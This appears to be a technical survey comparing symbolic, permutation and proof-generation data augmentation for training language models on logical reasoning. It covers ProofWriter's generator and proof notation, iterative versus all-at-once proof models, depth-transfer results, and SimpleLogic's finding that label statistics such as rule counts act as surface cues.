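# Data augmentation for logical reasoning in language models: symbolic, permutation and proof-generation approaches compared

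## Logic problems and three ways to make more of them

Data augmentation means enlarging a training set with examples that a program invents or derives from existing ones. For logical reasoning, each example is a logic problem with a few premises (statements to take as true), a hypothesis (a further statement), and a label marking whether the hypothesis follows from the premises. Researchers train language models on these problems in the hope that the models will reason better in general, including on text that no program generated. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) presented an early method in which researchers describe the behaviour they want in a formal language, generate formal examples of it, translate those into English, and train a model on the English. Later corpora use many variations of this method.

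### Why a program can write the problems

A large advantage of logic as a source of training data is that a machine can check the answers. Premises entail a hypothesis if the hypothesis holds in every situation where the premises hold. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) describes the usual test, in which a program called a solver checks whether the premises and the negation of the hypothesis can all be true at once. If they cannot, the hypothesis follows. To test for contradiction, the solver checks the premises with the hypothesis itself. If both combinations are possible, the premises neither entail nor contradict the hypothesis. The premises must also be consistent with one another. Inconsistent premises entail every statement, so a careful pipeline tests the premises alone first.

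No solver can decide every question in full first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if"). Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, therefore translate their problems into fragments that a solver can decide, and drop any query it fails to settle. A solver's verdict on a formula also applies to an English sentence only if the two mean the same thing. Generators avoid most of this problem by using fixed templates to turn formulas into sentences, which is much easier than recovering the formula behind a sentence somebody else wrote.

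The other reason to generate problems is that language models seem to learn deduction poorly from ordinary text. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, argue that people mostly think by reflex and that online debate is full of fallacies, so human writing gives models few good samples of reasoning to train on. Direct evidence for this is thin. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, had a language model count the explicit reasoning steps in about 4.5 million web documents from a pretraining corpus and found an average of 1.81 per document. The count was generous, since it included causal claims and analogies, and machines may have written some of the text. Still, an average that low suggests that long deductions are rare.

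Ansari and Liza looked at a more favourable source, a set of 386 derivations that people had written for a logic dataset, citing premises at every step. Only 202 passed every check. They rightly warn against reading this as a score for human reasoning. Of the 230 steps that did not follow from the premises they cited, 191 did follow from the full set, so the fault was usually in the citation. But a step that leaves out some of its supporting premises is still a bad example for teaching a model which premises support which conclusion.

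### The parts of a problem

Here is a small problem, shortened from one that Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) use as an illustration in *ProofWriter*:

1. Charlie is blue.
2. If someone is blue, they are kind.
3. Kind people are young.

Hypothesis: Charlie is young.

The label is entailment, because the premises prove the hypothesis. If the hypothesis were "Charlie is not young", the label would be contradiction, because the premises prove the opposite. If it were "Charlie is quiet", the label would be neutral, because the premises give no information about whether Charlie is quiet. Some datasets call these labels True, False and Unknown.

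The neutral label exists only under the open-world assumption, which treats a statement as unknown if the premises neither prove nor refute it. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the premises fail to prove counts as false, just as people assume there is no 9:15 train if the timetable doesn't list one. The three premises would then make "Charlie is quiet" false and "Charlie is not quiet" true. Because the correct answer can depend on the assumption, a model that learned one will get some answers wrong under the other.

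An inference rule licenses one step from premises to a conclusion. The most familiar is modus ponens: from F and "if F then G", conclude G. The letters stand for any statements at all, and the rule is valid because G is true whenever both premises are. (An invalid rule would be: from F and "F or G", conclude G.) A calculus is a stated set of rules. With modus ponens, and permission to apply a general rule to a particular person, the proof about Charlie takes two steps:

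- From premises 1 and 2: Charlie is kind.
- From that and premise 3: Charlie is young.

Tafjord and colleagues treat a proof as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows never form a loop. An arrow runs from each fact to the rule whose condition it helps to satisfy, and another runs from the rule to the new fact it yields. No statement can therefore support itself. Charlie's graph is a single chain that runs from blue through premise 2 to kind, then through premise 3 to young. Graphs branch when a rule has several conditions. Suppose the problem also included the premises that Charlie is big, that big people are rough, and that anyone both rough and young is quiet. It would then follow that Charlie is quiet, and the proof would have two branches that meet at the last step.

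Proof depth is the number of inference steps a problem is labelled as needing, and datasets differ in how they count steps. The branching proof just described has four steps (kind, young, rough, quiet), but its longest chain has three. If applying a general rule to Charlie counts as a separate step, the original two steps become four. The inference rules also affect which proofs are possible. If premises 2 and 3 can be combined into "blue people are young", there is a second two-step proof that Charlie is young, and it shares no step with the first. This is why Juran and colleagues separate a problem's planted depth, the length of the proof its generator sampled, from its certified depth, the number of steps that every proof must contain.

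Most generators also add distractors, which are premises that the intended proof does not use. An easy distractor is "Dave is white". A harder one is "If someone is blue and big, they are kind", which resembles premise 2 but includes a condition that the three original premises do not establish for Charlie. Such near misses are meant to teach a model when a rule does not apply.

### Three kinds of augmentation

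Symbolic augmentation makes new problems, or rewrites old ones, in a formal language and then puts them into English. Without its vocabulary, the Charlie problem has this form:

- A(c)
- for all x, if A(x) then B(x)
- for all x, if B(x) then C(x)
- hypothesis: C(c)

A program can fill the same logical form with other words without changing the proof or the label. For example, the premises could be "Dave is rough," "If someone is rough, they are green," and "Green people are round," and the hypothesis could be "Dave is round."

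Programs can sample a problem's logical form as well as its words. Clark and colleagues generate facts and rules at random, derive everything that follows from them, and pick hypotheses from the results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, work backward from a conclusion, generating premises that would yield it, then premises for those, until the proof reaches the chosen depth. The premises at the ends of the branches become the text of the problem. One proof can also supply all three labels. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, negate the hypothesis to get a contradiction and delete some of the premises to get a neutral problem; without "Kind people are young", for example, the remaining premises don't determine whether Charlie is young.

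Rewriting starts from an existing problem and replaces a premise with a logically equivalent one. The contrapositive of "if F then G" is "if not G then not F", so premise 2 becomes "If someone is not kind, they are not blue". This cannot change the label, but it changes the reasoning required. Modus ponens no longer gets from "Charlie is blue" to "Charlie is kind". The reasoner has to take the contrapositive first or use modus tollens, which infers that a rule's condition is false when its conclusion is false. The equivalence holds in classical logic, but ProofWriter's closed-world data allows no rules with negative conclusions, so the rewritten premise could not appear there.

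Permutation augmentation changes only the order of the premises. Three premises can be arranged in six orders. A solver treats all six as the same problem because a set of premises has no order. A language model reads words in sequence, so it receives six different inputs, and only 1-2-3 presents the premises in the order the proof uses them.

Proof steps can't be reordered as freely. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, He, He and colleagues (2025) record which steps depend on which and allow only orders that put every step after the ones it needs. Charlie's two steps have only one valid order because "Charlie is young" depends on "Charlie is kind". The longer proof that Charlie is quiet has three valid orders, because the step to "rough" can come before, between or after the steps to "kind" and "young", as long as "quiet" comes last. So permuting steps yields no new orders for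 a straight chain of any length, only for proofs that branch.

Proof-generation augmentation adds the derivation to the data, so that the model learns to write the steps as well as the label. For Charlie, the target text changes from "entailment" to something like "Charlie is blue and blue people are kind, so Charlie is kind; kind people are young, so Charlie is young; entailment". The steps can come from the generator, which built the proof into the problem, or from a theorem prover. They can also come from another language model, as in the work on step order, where GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, but proofs from a language model need more checking than those from a prover.

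Real systems often combine these approaches, so comparing them often means comparing parts of a single method. *Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020) combines symbolic and permutation augmentation by filling formal argument schemes with names and predicates and then shuffling the premises. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds proof generation. A program writes out the deductions that solve each generated puzzle, producing up to four solutions per puzzle that differ in wording and in the order in which the program applies the constraints.

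### Training on the result

The simplest use of the data is supervised fine-tuning on labels. The model reads the premises and the hypothesis, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct label more probable. Clark and colleagues trained this way. The procedure doesn't show the model how to reach the answer, so the model can learn to use any feature of the text that predicts the label instead of working out a proof.

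Fine-tuning on proofs works the same way, but with a longer target. In the 2024 corpus from Morishita and colleagues, the input is the facts and the hypothesis, and the output is the logical steps and the label. The model is not trained to predict the input, because the facts are made up at random and it should not learn to produce them. This training corrects the model at every step, but also teaches it to imitate one particular way of writing proofs.

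Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model without giving it a proof to copy. As *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and an update makes the rewarded answers more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which uses a verification function instead of a reward model, a separate network that scores answers in older forms of reinforcement learning. Generated logic problems suit the method because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a program can verify the final answer exactly without supervising the whole proof. However, a muddled argument about Charlie that happens to end in "entailment" earns the same reward as the correct two steps.

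The training method limits which augmentations are useful. Shuffled premises and rewritten rules can be used with all three methods, but shuffled proof steps are useful only when the model trains on proofs.

### Four kinds of transfer

We learn fairly little when a model does well on new problems from the same generator that produced its training data. Transfer, meaning improvement on problems unlike the training data, is more interesting, and the term covers four different things.

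One is transfer to deeper proofs. A model trained on two-step problems like Charlie's could be given two more statements, "Young people are rough" and "Rough people are green", and asked whether Charlie is green. It would have to apply the same inference rule four times.

Another is transfer to new rules or proof shapes. If the training data used only modus ponens, a test could keep premise 2, replace premise 1 with "Charlie is not kind", and ask whether Charlie is blue. The answer is contradiction, and it takes only one step to reach, but that kind of step does not appear in the training data. The branching proof that Charlie is quiet would similarly test transfer to a new proof shape.

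A test of transfer to another generator keeps the logic the same but changes the program that writes the problems. The 2023 corpus from Morishita and colleagues draws its words at random from a full vocabulary, so a Charlie-like problem in that style might begin "The hamburger runs" and then state that whatever runs answers. This test matters because every generator produces patterns that can become surface cues, which are features of the wording or statistics that predict the label without any reasoning. For example, if a program makes contradictions by negating the hypothesis, and rarely negates it otherwise, the word "not" in a hypothesis predicts the contradiction label. A model that relies on this cue will appear to reason well until it is tested on problems from a different generator.

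The last is transfer to natural text or other tasks. A person might write: "Charlie turned up in blue again. I have never met an unkind person who wears that colour, and around here the kind ones are all young." The deduction is nearly the same, but the reader has to find it first and decide whether "I have never met" amounts to "there are none". Everyday inference also relies on unstated premises, such as that someone who is dancing is moving. Mathematics and programming problems are even further from the Charlie problem, sharing very little with it except stepwise deduction.

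In practice, tests tend to mix these differences. A problem from another generator may also be deeper and use unfamiliar rules, so when a model fails on it, the score alone does not show which difference caused the failure.

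## ProofWriter: generated rulebases with proofs

ProofWriter refers to both a dataset and the models that Tafjord and colleagues trained on it. The dataset repairs and extends RuleTaker, which Clark and colleagues built to test whether a language model can learn to apply rules written in English. ProofWriter keeps most of RuleTaker's generator, including the vocabulary of the Charlie problem.

### How RuleTaker makes a problem

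Each problem begins as a small random rulebase in Datalog, a simple formal language of facts and if-then rules. The program draws a few names and adjectives from short fixed lists and combines them into at most 16 facts and 9 rules. Because there are so few words, the conclusion of one rule often matches a condition of another, so the rules chain. Half of the examples describe only people's attributes, as with Charlie, while the rest describe animals and add relations such as "The cat chases the dog". A rule can have only one variable (the "someone" in "If someone is blue"), so the generator can't produce a rule like "a parent's parent is a grandparent", which needs three.

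The program then applies every rule wherever its conditions hold, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The process always ends because a small set of names and adjectives can form only finitely many facts. If the deepest conclusion is too shallow for the dataset, the program discards the rulebase and samples another.

The program then picks one true conclusion at each depth as a hypothesis and makes a false one by negating a conclusion of the same depth. It adds an equal number of hypotheses from facts that the rulebase doesn't prove. These are false under the closed-world assumption, so the program leaves half unchanged and negates the rest to make them true, which keeps true and false labels equally common. Templates turn the result into English. For example, the rule that big people are rough can become "If someone is big then they are rough", "All big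 people are rough" or "Big people are rough".

In RuleTaker and ProofWriter, depth is the number of rule applications in the longest chain of the shallowest proof. Substituting a particular person into a general rule doesn't count as a separate step, so "Charlie is young" has depth 2 and "Charlie is quiet" has depth 3. At depth 0, the hypothesis is one of the premises.

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that classifies text rather than generating it, to label each hypothesis true or false. The model labelled 97.6% of depth-5 problems correctly after training on problems up to depth 3, but only 37.2% after training up to depth 2, which is worse than guessing. A model trained on depth 0 alone did worst, at 11.2%. In its training data, a fact was true only if the text stated it, so the model learned to label every other fact false. It therefore failed on most of the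 deep test questions, which were about true facts that had to be derived.

Even the best models had a weakness that the labels did not reveal. Clark and colleagues tested true hypotheses by deleting one premise at a time. Deleting a premise that every proof needs should change the answer to false, but the model made that change only 81% of the time and otherwise still answered "true".

### What ProofWriter changed

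RuleTaker's treatment of "not" had errors. Under the closed-world assumption, a "not" in a rule's condition holds whenever the rulebase fails to prove the fact, but this doesn't work if rules depend on each other in a circle. Suppose a rulebase contains only "If Bob is not kind then Bob is nice" and "If Bob is not nice then Bob is kind". Bob could be either, and the rules don't determine which. RuleTaker's checker should have excluded such rulebases, but a bug let a few through. Other rulebases contained rules like "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy", which Datalog forbids because applying them requires a list of everyone who exists.

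Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the data without these faults. They also made a second version that uses the open-world assumption, allows negative facts and negative rule conclusions, and adds the label Unknown. Each version has five datasets, D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5, named after the maximum depth of their questions. Each dataset has about 100,000 questions, but many share a rulebase. The questions in the closed-world D5 set come from 4,935 rulebases, so it has less variety than its size suggests.

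The proofs are the most important addition for training. Every rulebase comes with all possible proofs of all its conclusions, more than 3,000 for some D5 questions. The Allen Institute for AI (2020) distributes the data under a licence that permits reuse with attribution. A later audit by Juran and colleagues found that most of the stated depth is unavoidable but that the labels follow a surface cue.

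### Turning a proof into text

A proof is a graph and a language model writes strings, so Tafjord and colleagues needed a notation. Each premise gets an identifier, as does each conclusion along the way. In this notation, the two-step proof that Charlie is young becomes:

`# rule3%conc1 # rule2%conc2 fact1`

A key follows the string and spells out the conclusions (conc1: Charlie is young; conc2: Charlie is kind). The "%" sign ties a rule to the conclusion it yields, and "#" means that this conclusion follows from whatever comes next. So conc1 follows by rule 3 from conc2, which follows by rule 2 from fact 1. If a rule has two conditions, "&" introduces the two sub-proofs that satisfy them. The longer proof that Charlie is quiet, with the three extra premises numbered 4 to 6, looks like this:

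`# rule6%conc1 & # rule5%conc2 fact4 # rule3%conc3 # rule2%conc4 fact1`

Every operator comes before what it applies to, so the proof string needs no brackets. Another kind of identifier marks negative facts that hold only because nothing proves the positive version. If a hypothesis has no proof, the target is the word "None". If it has several, the training data uses one of the shortest, chosen at random.

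### All at once or one step at a time

Tafjord and colleagues fine-tuned T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that takes text in and writes text out, in two different ways.

The all-at-once model reads the rulebase and the hypothesis, then writes the answer and the whole proof. After training on questions up to depth 5, it produced an exactly correct proof for 86.4% of the depth-5 questions in the original RuleTaker problems, compared with 65.1% for PRover, an earlier system that used a classifier to pick out the sentences and links of a proof. The output order is awkward for reasoning because the answer comes before the proof, so the model can't use the proof to work out the answer. The proof string also starts with the final step, so the model has to write the end of the argument before the steps that lead to it.

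The iterative model takes a rulebase as input, without the hypothesis, and generates one new conclusion that follows by a single rule, together with the one-step proof. To train it, Tafjord and colleagues turned each rulebase into a sequence of examples. For a theory C with three implications, I1, I2 and I3, the first example has C as the input and I1 as the target. The second adds I1 to the input and has I2 as the target, and the third adds I2 and has I3 as the target. In the fourth, the input contains all three implications and the target is "None".

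Suppose C consists of the three Charlie premises plus "Charlie is big" and "Big people are rough". One possible sequence is:

| Text the model reads | Target |
|---|---|
| C | Charlie is kind |
| C, "Charlie is kind" | Charlie is rough |
| C, "Charlie is kind", "Charlie is rough" | Charlie is young |
| C and all three conclusions | None |

The implications appear in random order, except that each one must come after any others its proof depends on. Here, "Charlie is rough" could have come first or last, but "Charlie is young" had to come after "Charlie is kind". This restriction keeps every target to one rule application. "Charlie is young" has depth 2 in the original problem, but by the time the model has to produce it, "Charlie is kind" is already in the text. An average closed-world D3 rulebase has 5.1 implications, so it yields about six training examples.

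At test time the model runs in a loop, adding each new conclusion to the text until it outputs "None". A program then searches the conclusions for the hypothesis. If it finds the hypothesis, the answer is true, and the program assembles the full proof from the one-step pieces. If it finds the negation, the answer is false. If it finds neither, the answer depends on whether the open- or closed-world assumption applies. The "None" examples therefore affect accuracy as well as computation, since a model that stopped too early would mislabel provable hypotheses.

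### Training to depth 3, testing to depth 5

To compare the two methods on deeper proofs, Tafjord and colleagues trained both on rulebases from the sets up to D3 and tested them on D5. A proof counted as correct only if it matched one of the annotated proofs exactly. These are the closed-world results for provable questions, in percent:

| Depth | Answer, all-at-once | Answer, iterative | Proof, all-at-once | Proof, iterative |
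|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

The all-at-once model wrote somewhat better proofs up to depth 3. At greater depths its proofs got far worse, while the iterative model's proofs barely declined. An all-at-once model trained on D5 reached 89.3% at depth 5, and the iterative model came within two points of that without training on questions deeper than 3.

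The all-at-once model also got many answers right that it could not prove. The gap between answer and proof accuracy was even larger in the open-world version, where at depth 5 the model gave the right answer 93.7% of the time and a correct proof 35.1% of the time. Tafjord and colleagues also asked the same model about each proof step as a separate question. At depth 5 in the closed-world test, only 13.8% of proofs were both correct and confirmed at every step, so the model failed to confirm at least one step in about half of its correct proofs.

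One-step training generalizes to greater depth because each inference step is nearly the same task at any depth. A depth-5 question required the all-at-once model to produce a longer and more deeply nested string than any in its training data. The iterative model only had to repeat a familiar task, inferring what follows next from a set of facts and rules. Errors can still accumulate over the steps, but each step was reliable enough that the proof score fell by less than eight points between depth 1 and depth 5. The iterative method also depended less on model size. With T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, it still reached 85.4% at depth 5, while the all-at-once method dropped to 12.4%.

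The comparison is imperfect because the iterative model's training set also included about a fifth of the shallower D0 to D2 rulebases. More importantly, D3 limits the depth of its questions but not of its rulebases, some of which have conclusions as deep as 7. The iterative model trained on sequences covering every conclusion, so it probably saw a few steps from the upper levels of deep proofs, whereas the all-at-once model never had to write such a proof. This may have helped the iterative model a little, but it seems unlikely to account for a gap of 60 points.

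The loop derives everything that follows from the rulebase, relevant or not, before checking whether the hypothesis is among the conclusions. The D5 rulebase with the most conclusions has 21, so it requires 22 calls to the model, compared with one for the all-at-once method. Each conclusion also adds a sentence to the input, which in a few cases reached T5's default limit of 512 tokens (word pieces). Larger rulebases would need a way to choose which facts to keep in the input, or a strategy that works backward from the hypothesis. Exhaustive derivation is possible only because these rulebases have finitely many consequences.

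The exhaustive search is an advantage when the goal is to find every implication. On closed-world D5 rulebases, the iterative model produced exactly the right set of implications 93.9% of the time, compared with 44.6% for a model trained to write the whole list at once.

### Rulebases and wording from outside the generator

The depth test uses the same generator throughout. Birds-Electricity, six small test sets that Clark and colleagues built by hand, tests transfer to rulebases from another source. Two of the sets are slightly different wordings of a classic logic puzzle in which birds can fly unless they are abnormal, and ostriches and wounded birds are abnormal. The other four describe toy electrical circuits using five to twelve rules, such as when a light bulb glows.

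Without any training on these rulebases, the all-at-once model gave correct proofs for 84.5% of the questions and the iterative model for 97.0%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the largest circuit rulebase, Electricity4, which supplies 4,224 of the 5,270 questions. The models scored 82.0% and 97.1% on it. The all-at-once model did better on the bird puzzles, 100% to 95%, but each set has only 40 questions, so the gap is two questions per set.

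A RuleTaker classifier trained only to depth 1 had scored 97.5% on Electricity4, but one trained to depth 5 had scored 76.7%. Clark and colleagues traced most of the errors to hypotheses that match the conclusion of a rule whose conditions don't hold, especially when the conditions are about something other than the subject of the hypothesis. For example, one rule from a smaller circuit concludes that a bell is ringing from two conditions about the circuit, that it includes a bell and that it carries a current. The random generator seldom produces questions like that, so more training on its deeper problems didn't help. The iterative model may have avoided these errors because it derives its conclusions before it considers the hypothesis, so an unusual hypothesis can't affect them.

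ParaRules tests models on paraphrased sentences. Clark and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rephrase the templated sentences, then used the paraphrases to assemble 40,000 questions on about 2,000 rulebases. For example, "Bob is cold" might become a sentence about Bob sitting in the snow and crying. The text is still far from ordinary prose, because the underlying logic is unchanged and no deduction relies on outside facts.

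The classifier trained to depth 5 on templated English scored 66.6% on ParaRules overall and 25.4% at depth 4. A new classifier trained on paraphrased examples and templated ones up to depth 3 scored 98.8% and 90.1%. The all-at-once ProofWriter model, trained on the same kind of mixture, gave correct proofs for 98.5% of ParaRules questions. So models could learn to handle the paraphrases well, but training on templates alone wasn't enough. Some of the labels are also logically debatable. In one paraphrase, Charlie has green teeth, which the dataset counts as "Charlie is green".

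### Finding a missing fact

Tafjord and colleagues also used the open-world rulebases to make training data for abduction, which here means finding a fact that would make an unproved hypothesis provable. Suppose the text contains only "If someone is blue, they are kind" and "Kind people are young", and the hypothesis is "Charlie is young". The model should list both "Charlie is blue" and "Charlie is kind", because adding either one would complete a proof. The hypothesis itself doesn't count as an answer. To build the answers, a program checks every possible pair of added fact and hypothesis with a theorem prover, which is feasible only because the vocabulary is so small.

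After training on abduction problems from D3, T5-11B listed exactly the right missing facts for 93.5% of the problems from D5. It found 98.7% of the missing facts that completed proofs of depth 1, but 78.1% of those that completed proofs of depth 5.

### ProofWriter and newer models

The T5 scores come from an older kind of experiment, in which a model is trained on tens of thousands of examples from the same generator as the test set. Recent work mostly uses ProofWriter to test models without special training on it. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested five commercial models, most of them among their developers' cheaper ones, on 225 open-world problems spread evenly over depths 1 to 5. The models averaged 87.0% when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, ranging from 72.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 96.0% for GPT-5 Nano. The average rose to 97.2% when they instead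 translated each problem into first-order logic and left the deduction to a theorem prover. ProofWriter's short, regular sentences are easy to translate, so much of the remaining difficulty for these models lies in the deduction.

When Canoğlu and Qara asked for explicit proof trees, the models answered "uncertain" on 18.7% of the ProofWriter problems that have a definite answer, and almost never gave the opposite label. A prover confirmed about 95% of the steps the models wrote. They were mostly reasoning correctly but stopping too soon, and the iterative ProofWriter's "None" examples train against this mistake.

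Small models still struggle when they don't write out their steps. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to predict the next step of a proof on problems from a different generator. The problems started easy and gradually required the model to look further ahead. The model then scored 54.9% on open-world ProofWriter, compared with 40.6% after equal training without the gradual increase. This is some evidence of transfer between generators, but it comes from a single training run, and the score had dipped to 33.6% at an earlier stage.

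Depth 5 is no longer very difficult for the strongest models. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight models on true-or-false problems of up to 22 steps, built with the logic programming language Prolog. Most models' accuracy declined sharply only after depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed accurate through depth 12, and GPT-5.5 stayed accurate to depth 16 but began to fail at depths 20 to 22.

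## SimpleLogic and PrOntoQA: whether models learn the logic or the generator

The same program generated most of ProofWriter's training and test problems, so a model could score well by learning deduction or by learning patterns in the program's output. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found a way to distinguish the two. They defined SimpleLogic, a class of problems so restricted that they could write by hand the weights of a model that solves them. They then sampled training problems from this class in two ways and tested each trained model on problems sampled both ways.

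### A task that BERT can solve on paper

Every SimpleLogic problem is about one person, Alice. It has facts such as "Alice is tender", rules such as "If dull and mean, then elegant", and a hypothesis about one more adjective. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. The adjectives have no meaning beyond their place in the rules. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion. The language has no "not" and no "or". The label is true if the facts and rules prove the hypothesis and false otherwise, as under the closed-world assumption.

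Depth runs from 0 to 6. For a provable hypothesis, it is the depth of the shallowest proof, as in ProofWriter. For an unprovable one, it is how far back from the hypothesis a reasoner must go to see that every possible proof fails.

Forward chaining, the repeated rule application that RuleTaker's generator uses to derive conclusions, solves all of these problems. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT, RoBERTa's direct predecessor, can carry it out. BERT passes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention step that copies information between positions in the text and a small network that processes each position separately.

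In their construction, the first layer turns every rule into four slots, three for conditions and one for the conclusion. A slot holds a code for an adjective and a number recording whether the adjective has a proof yet. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true. In each later layer, attention matches every condition with the rules that conclude the same adjective and copies over the recorded truth value. The copying is slightly inexact, so a proved condition ends up with a value between 0.8 and 1, and an unproved one with a value between 0 and 0.2. The small network then takes the three values a, b and c and computes

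10 × [max(0, a + b + c − 2.3) − max(0, a + b + c − 2.4)].

Three proved conditions add up to at least 2.4, so the result is exactly 1 and the rule's conclusion counts as proved. If any condition is unproved, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. One layer therefore performs one round of forward chaining on all the rules at once, and a BERT with n layers can solve any problem that needs up to n − 2 steps. Zhang and colleagues built the 12-layer version, and it solved every problem up to depth 10. So if BERT fails to learn SimpleLogic at depth 6, lack of capacity can't be the reason.

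### Two samplers for one task

Sampling uniformly from all SimpleLogic problems would give a poor training set. There are so many more large problems than small ones that over 99.99% of the sample would have the maximum 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other samplers.

Rule-priority sampling picks the number of adjectives, rules and facts at random, generates random rules and facts, chooses a hypothesis, and runs forward chaining to find the label. Label-priority sampling starts from the answers. It arranges the adjectives in layers, marks each true or false at random, and writes rules consistent with those values. Above the bottom layer, a true adjective gets a rule whose conditions are true adjectives from the layer below, and a false adjective gets one whose conditions are false. The program then adds random rules, rejecting any that would derive a false adjective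 from true ones. The true adjectives in the bottom layer become the facts.

Either sampler can in principle produce any problem in the class, and forward chaining is the right method for both. Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 problems from each, 80,000 at every depth, and trained BERT on the labels. These are the test accuracies in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
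|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

The rule-priority model transferred well to label-priority problems up to about depth 3, then got steadily worse. The label-priority model was almost perfect on its own problems but did little better than chance on rule-priority problems at depth 2. Its accuracy on those problems then rose with depth, which would be very odd if it were chaining rules, since more steps give more chances for a mistake.

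Training on both samplers together did not solve the problem. The model reached at least 95.6% accuracy at every depth, but its accuracy at depth 6 dropped to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues adjusted the label-priority sampler so that hypotheses tended to have more alternative proofs. Forward chaining works just as well on the adjusted problems.

### Why the number of rules predicts the label

Zhang and colleagues trace these failures to surface cues they call statistical features. The simplest is the number of rules, whose correlation with the answer comes from the logic itself rather than from careless programming.

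Deduction in SimpleLogic is monotonic, meaning that a proof remains valid when premises are added. A new rule can therefore change a label from false to true but never from true to false. Suppose a program adds random rules one at a time to a fixed set of facts, and let p(r) be the probability that the hypothesis is provable after r rules. Then p(r + 1) equals p(r) plus the probability that the new rule completes the first proof. This added probability can't be negative, so p(r) never decreases as rules are added.

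A tiny case shows how strong the effect can be. The only fact is "Charlie is blue" and the hypothesis is "Charlie is young". There are six possible one-condition rules connecting blue, kind and young, and the program draws some of them without repetition. The hypothesis is provable if the draw includes "If blue, then young", or both "If blue, then kind" and "If kind, then young". Counting the possible draws gives:

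| Rules drawn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis provable | 0% | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, a model that answers "true" whenever there are three or more rules, whatever they are, will be right 85% of the time.

The real data has the same pattern. In rule-priority problems, 49.9% of the hypotheses are true when there are 38 rules, and 92.7% are true when there are 80. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of rules also predicts the label in label-priority and uniformly sampled problems. The derivation above doesn't directly cover label-priority sampling, which chooses the labels first and then rules that fit them. The correlation there has a somewhat different shape, so a model that relies on rule counts learns something from one sampler that is wrong for the other.

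A version of the argument holds for problems with three labels. In classical logic, adding premises can turn a neutral problem into an entailment or a contradiction, but can't turn it back as long as the premises stay consistent. Shorter problems therefore tend to be neutral more often. A generator that makes neutral problems by deleting premises strengthens this link between length and label unless it replaces them with distractors. ProofWriter's closed-world rules are a partial exception, since a new fact can block a rule that has "not" in its conditions.

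### Removing one cue leaves others

The obvious remedy is to discard problems until half of the labels are true at every rule count, but this wastes many problems when one label is rare. If the rarer label makes up a share q of the problems at some rule count, keeping N balanced problems requires N/2 with that label, which means generating about N/(2q) problems. At 80 rules, q is 7.3%, so the sampler must generate almost seven problems for each one it keeps.

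Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many rule-priority problems as they needed and balanced the labels at each rule count up to 80, which covers about 90% of the data. Balancing up to 110 rules would have required more than a hundred times as many problems as they needed. On the balanced test set, the original rule-priority model scored 88.3% at depth 6, down from 95.5%, so it had been using the rule count. A new model trained on balanced data did better on label-priority problems, scoring 68.1% at depth 6 instead of 57.3%, but this was still about 30 points below the model trained on label-priority problems.

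Other cues remain after this balancing. More facts make a hypothesis more likely to be provable, for the same reason that more rules do. Longer rules make it less likely, because every condition must hold for the rule to apply. Combinations of cues are even more informative. In the rule-priority data, 90.8% of hypotheses are true when there are 15 facts. The share rises to 97.5% if the average rule length (counting each fact as a rule of length one) also falls in a narrow range, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. By the formula above, balancing these three cases would take roughly 5, 20 and 56 times as much data.

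Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that removing all the cues together is computationally infeasible. This is convincing for problems that are generated blindly and then filtered, but less so for generated data in general, because a program can also build in some of the balance. For example, it could write problems in pairs, replacing one essential rule in the second problem with another of the same length so that the hypothesis can no longer be proved. The two problems would match in number of facts, number of rules and rule length but have opposite labels, although subtler cues could remain.

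### PrOntoQA and reasoning from examples in the prompt

Surface cues can also mislead researchers who don't train a model. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA to examine the reasoning that models write out when their prompt contains solved examples. The model's weights stay fixed, so PrOntoQA tests prompting rather than training.

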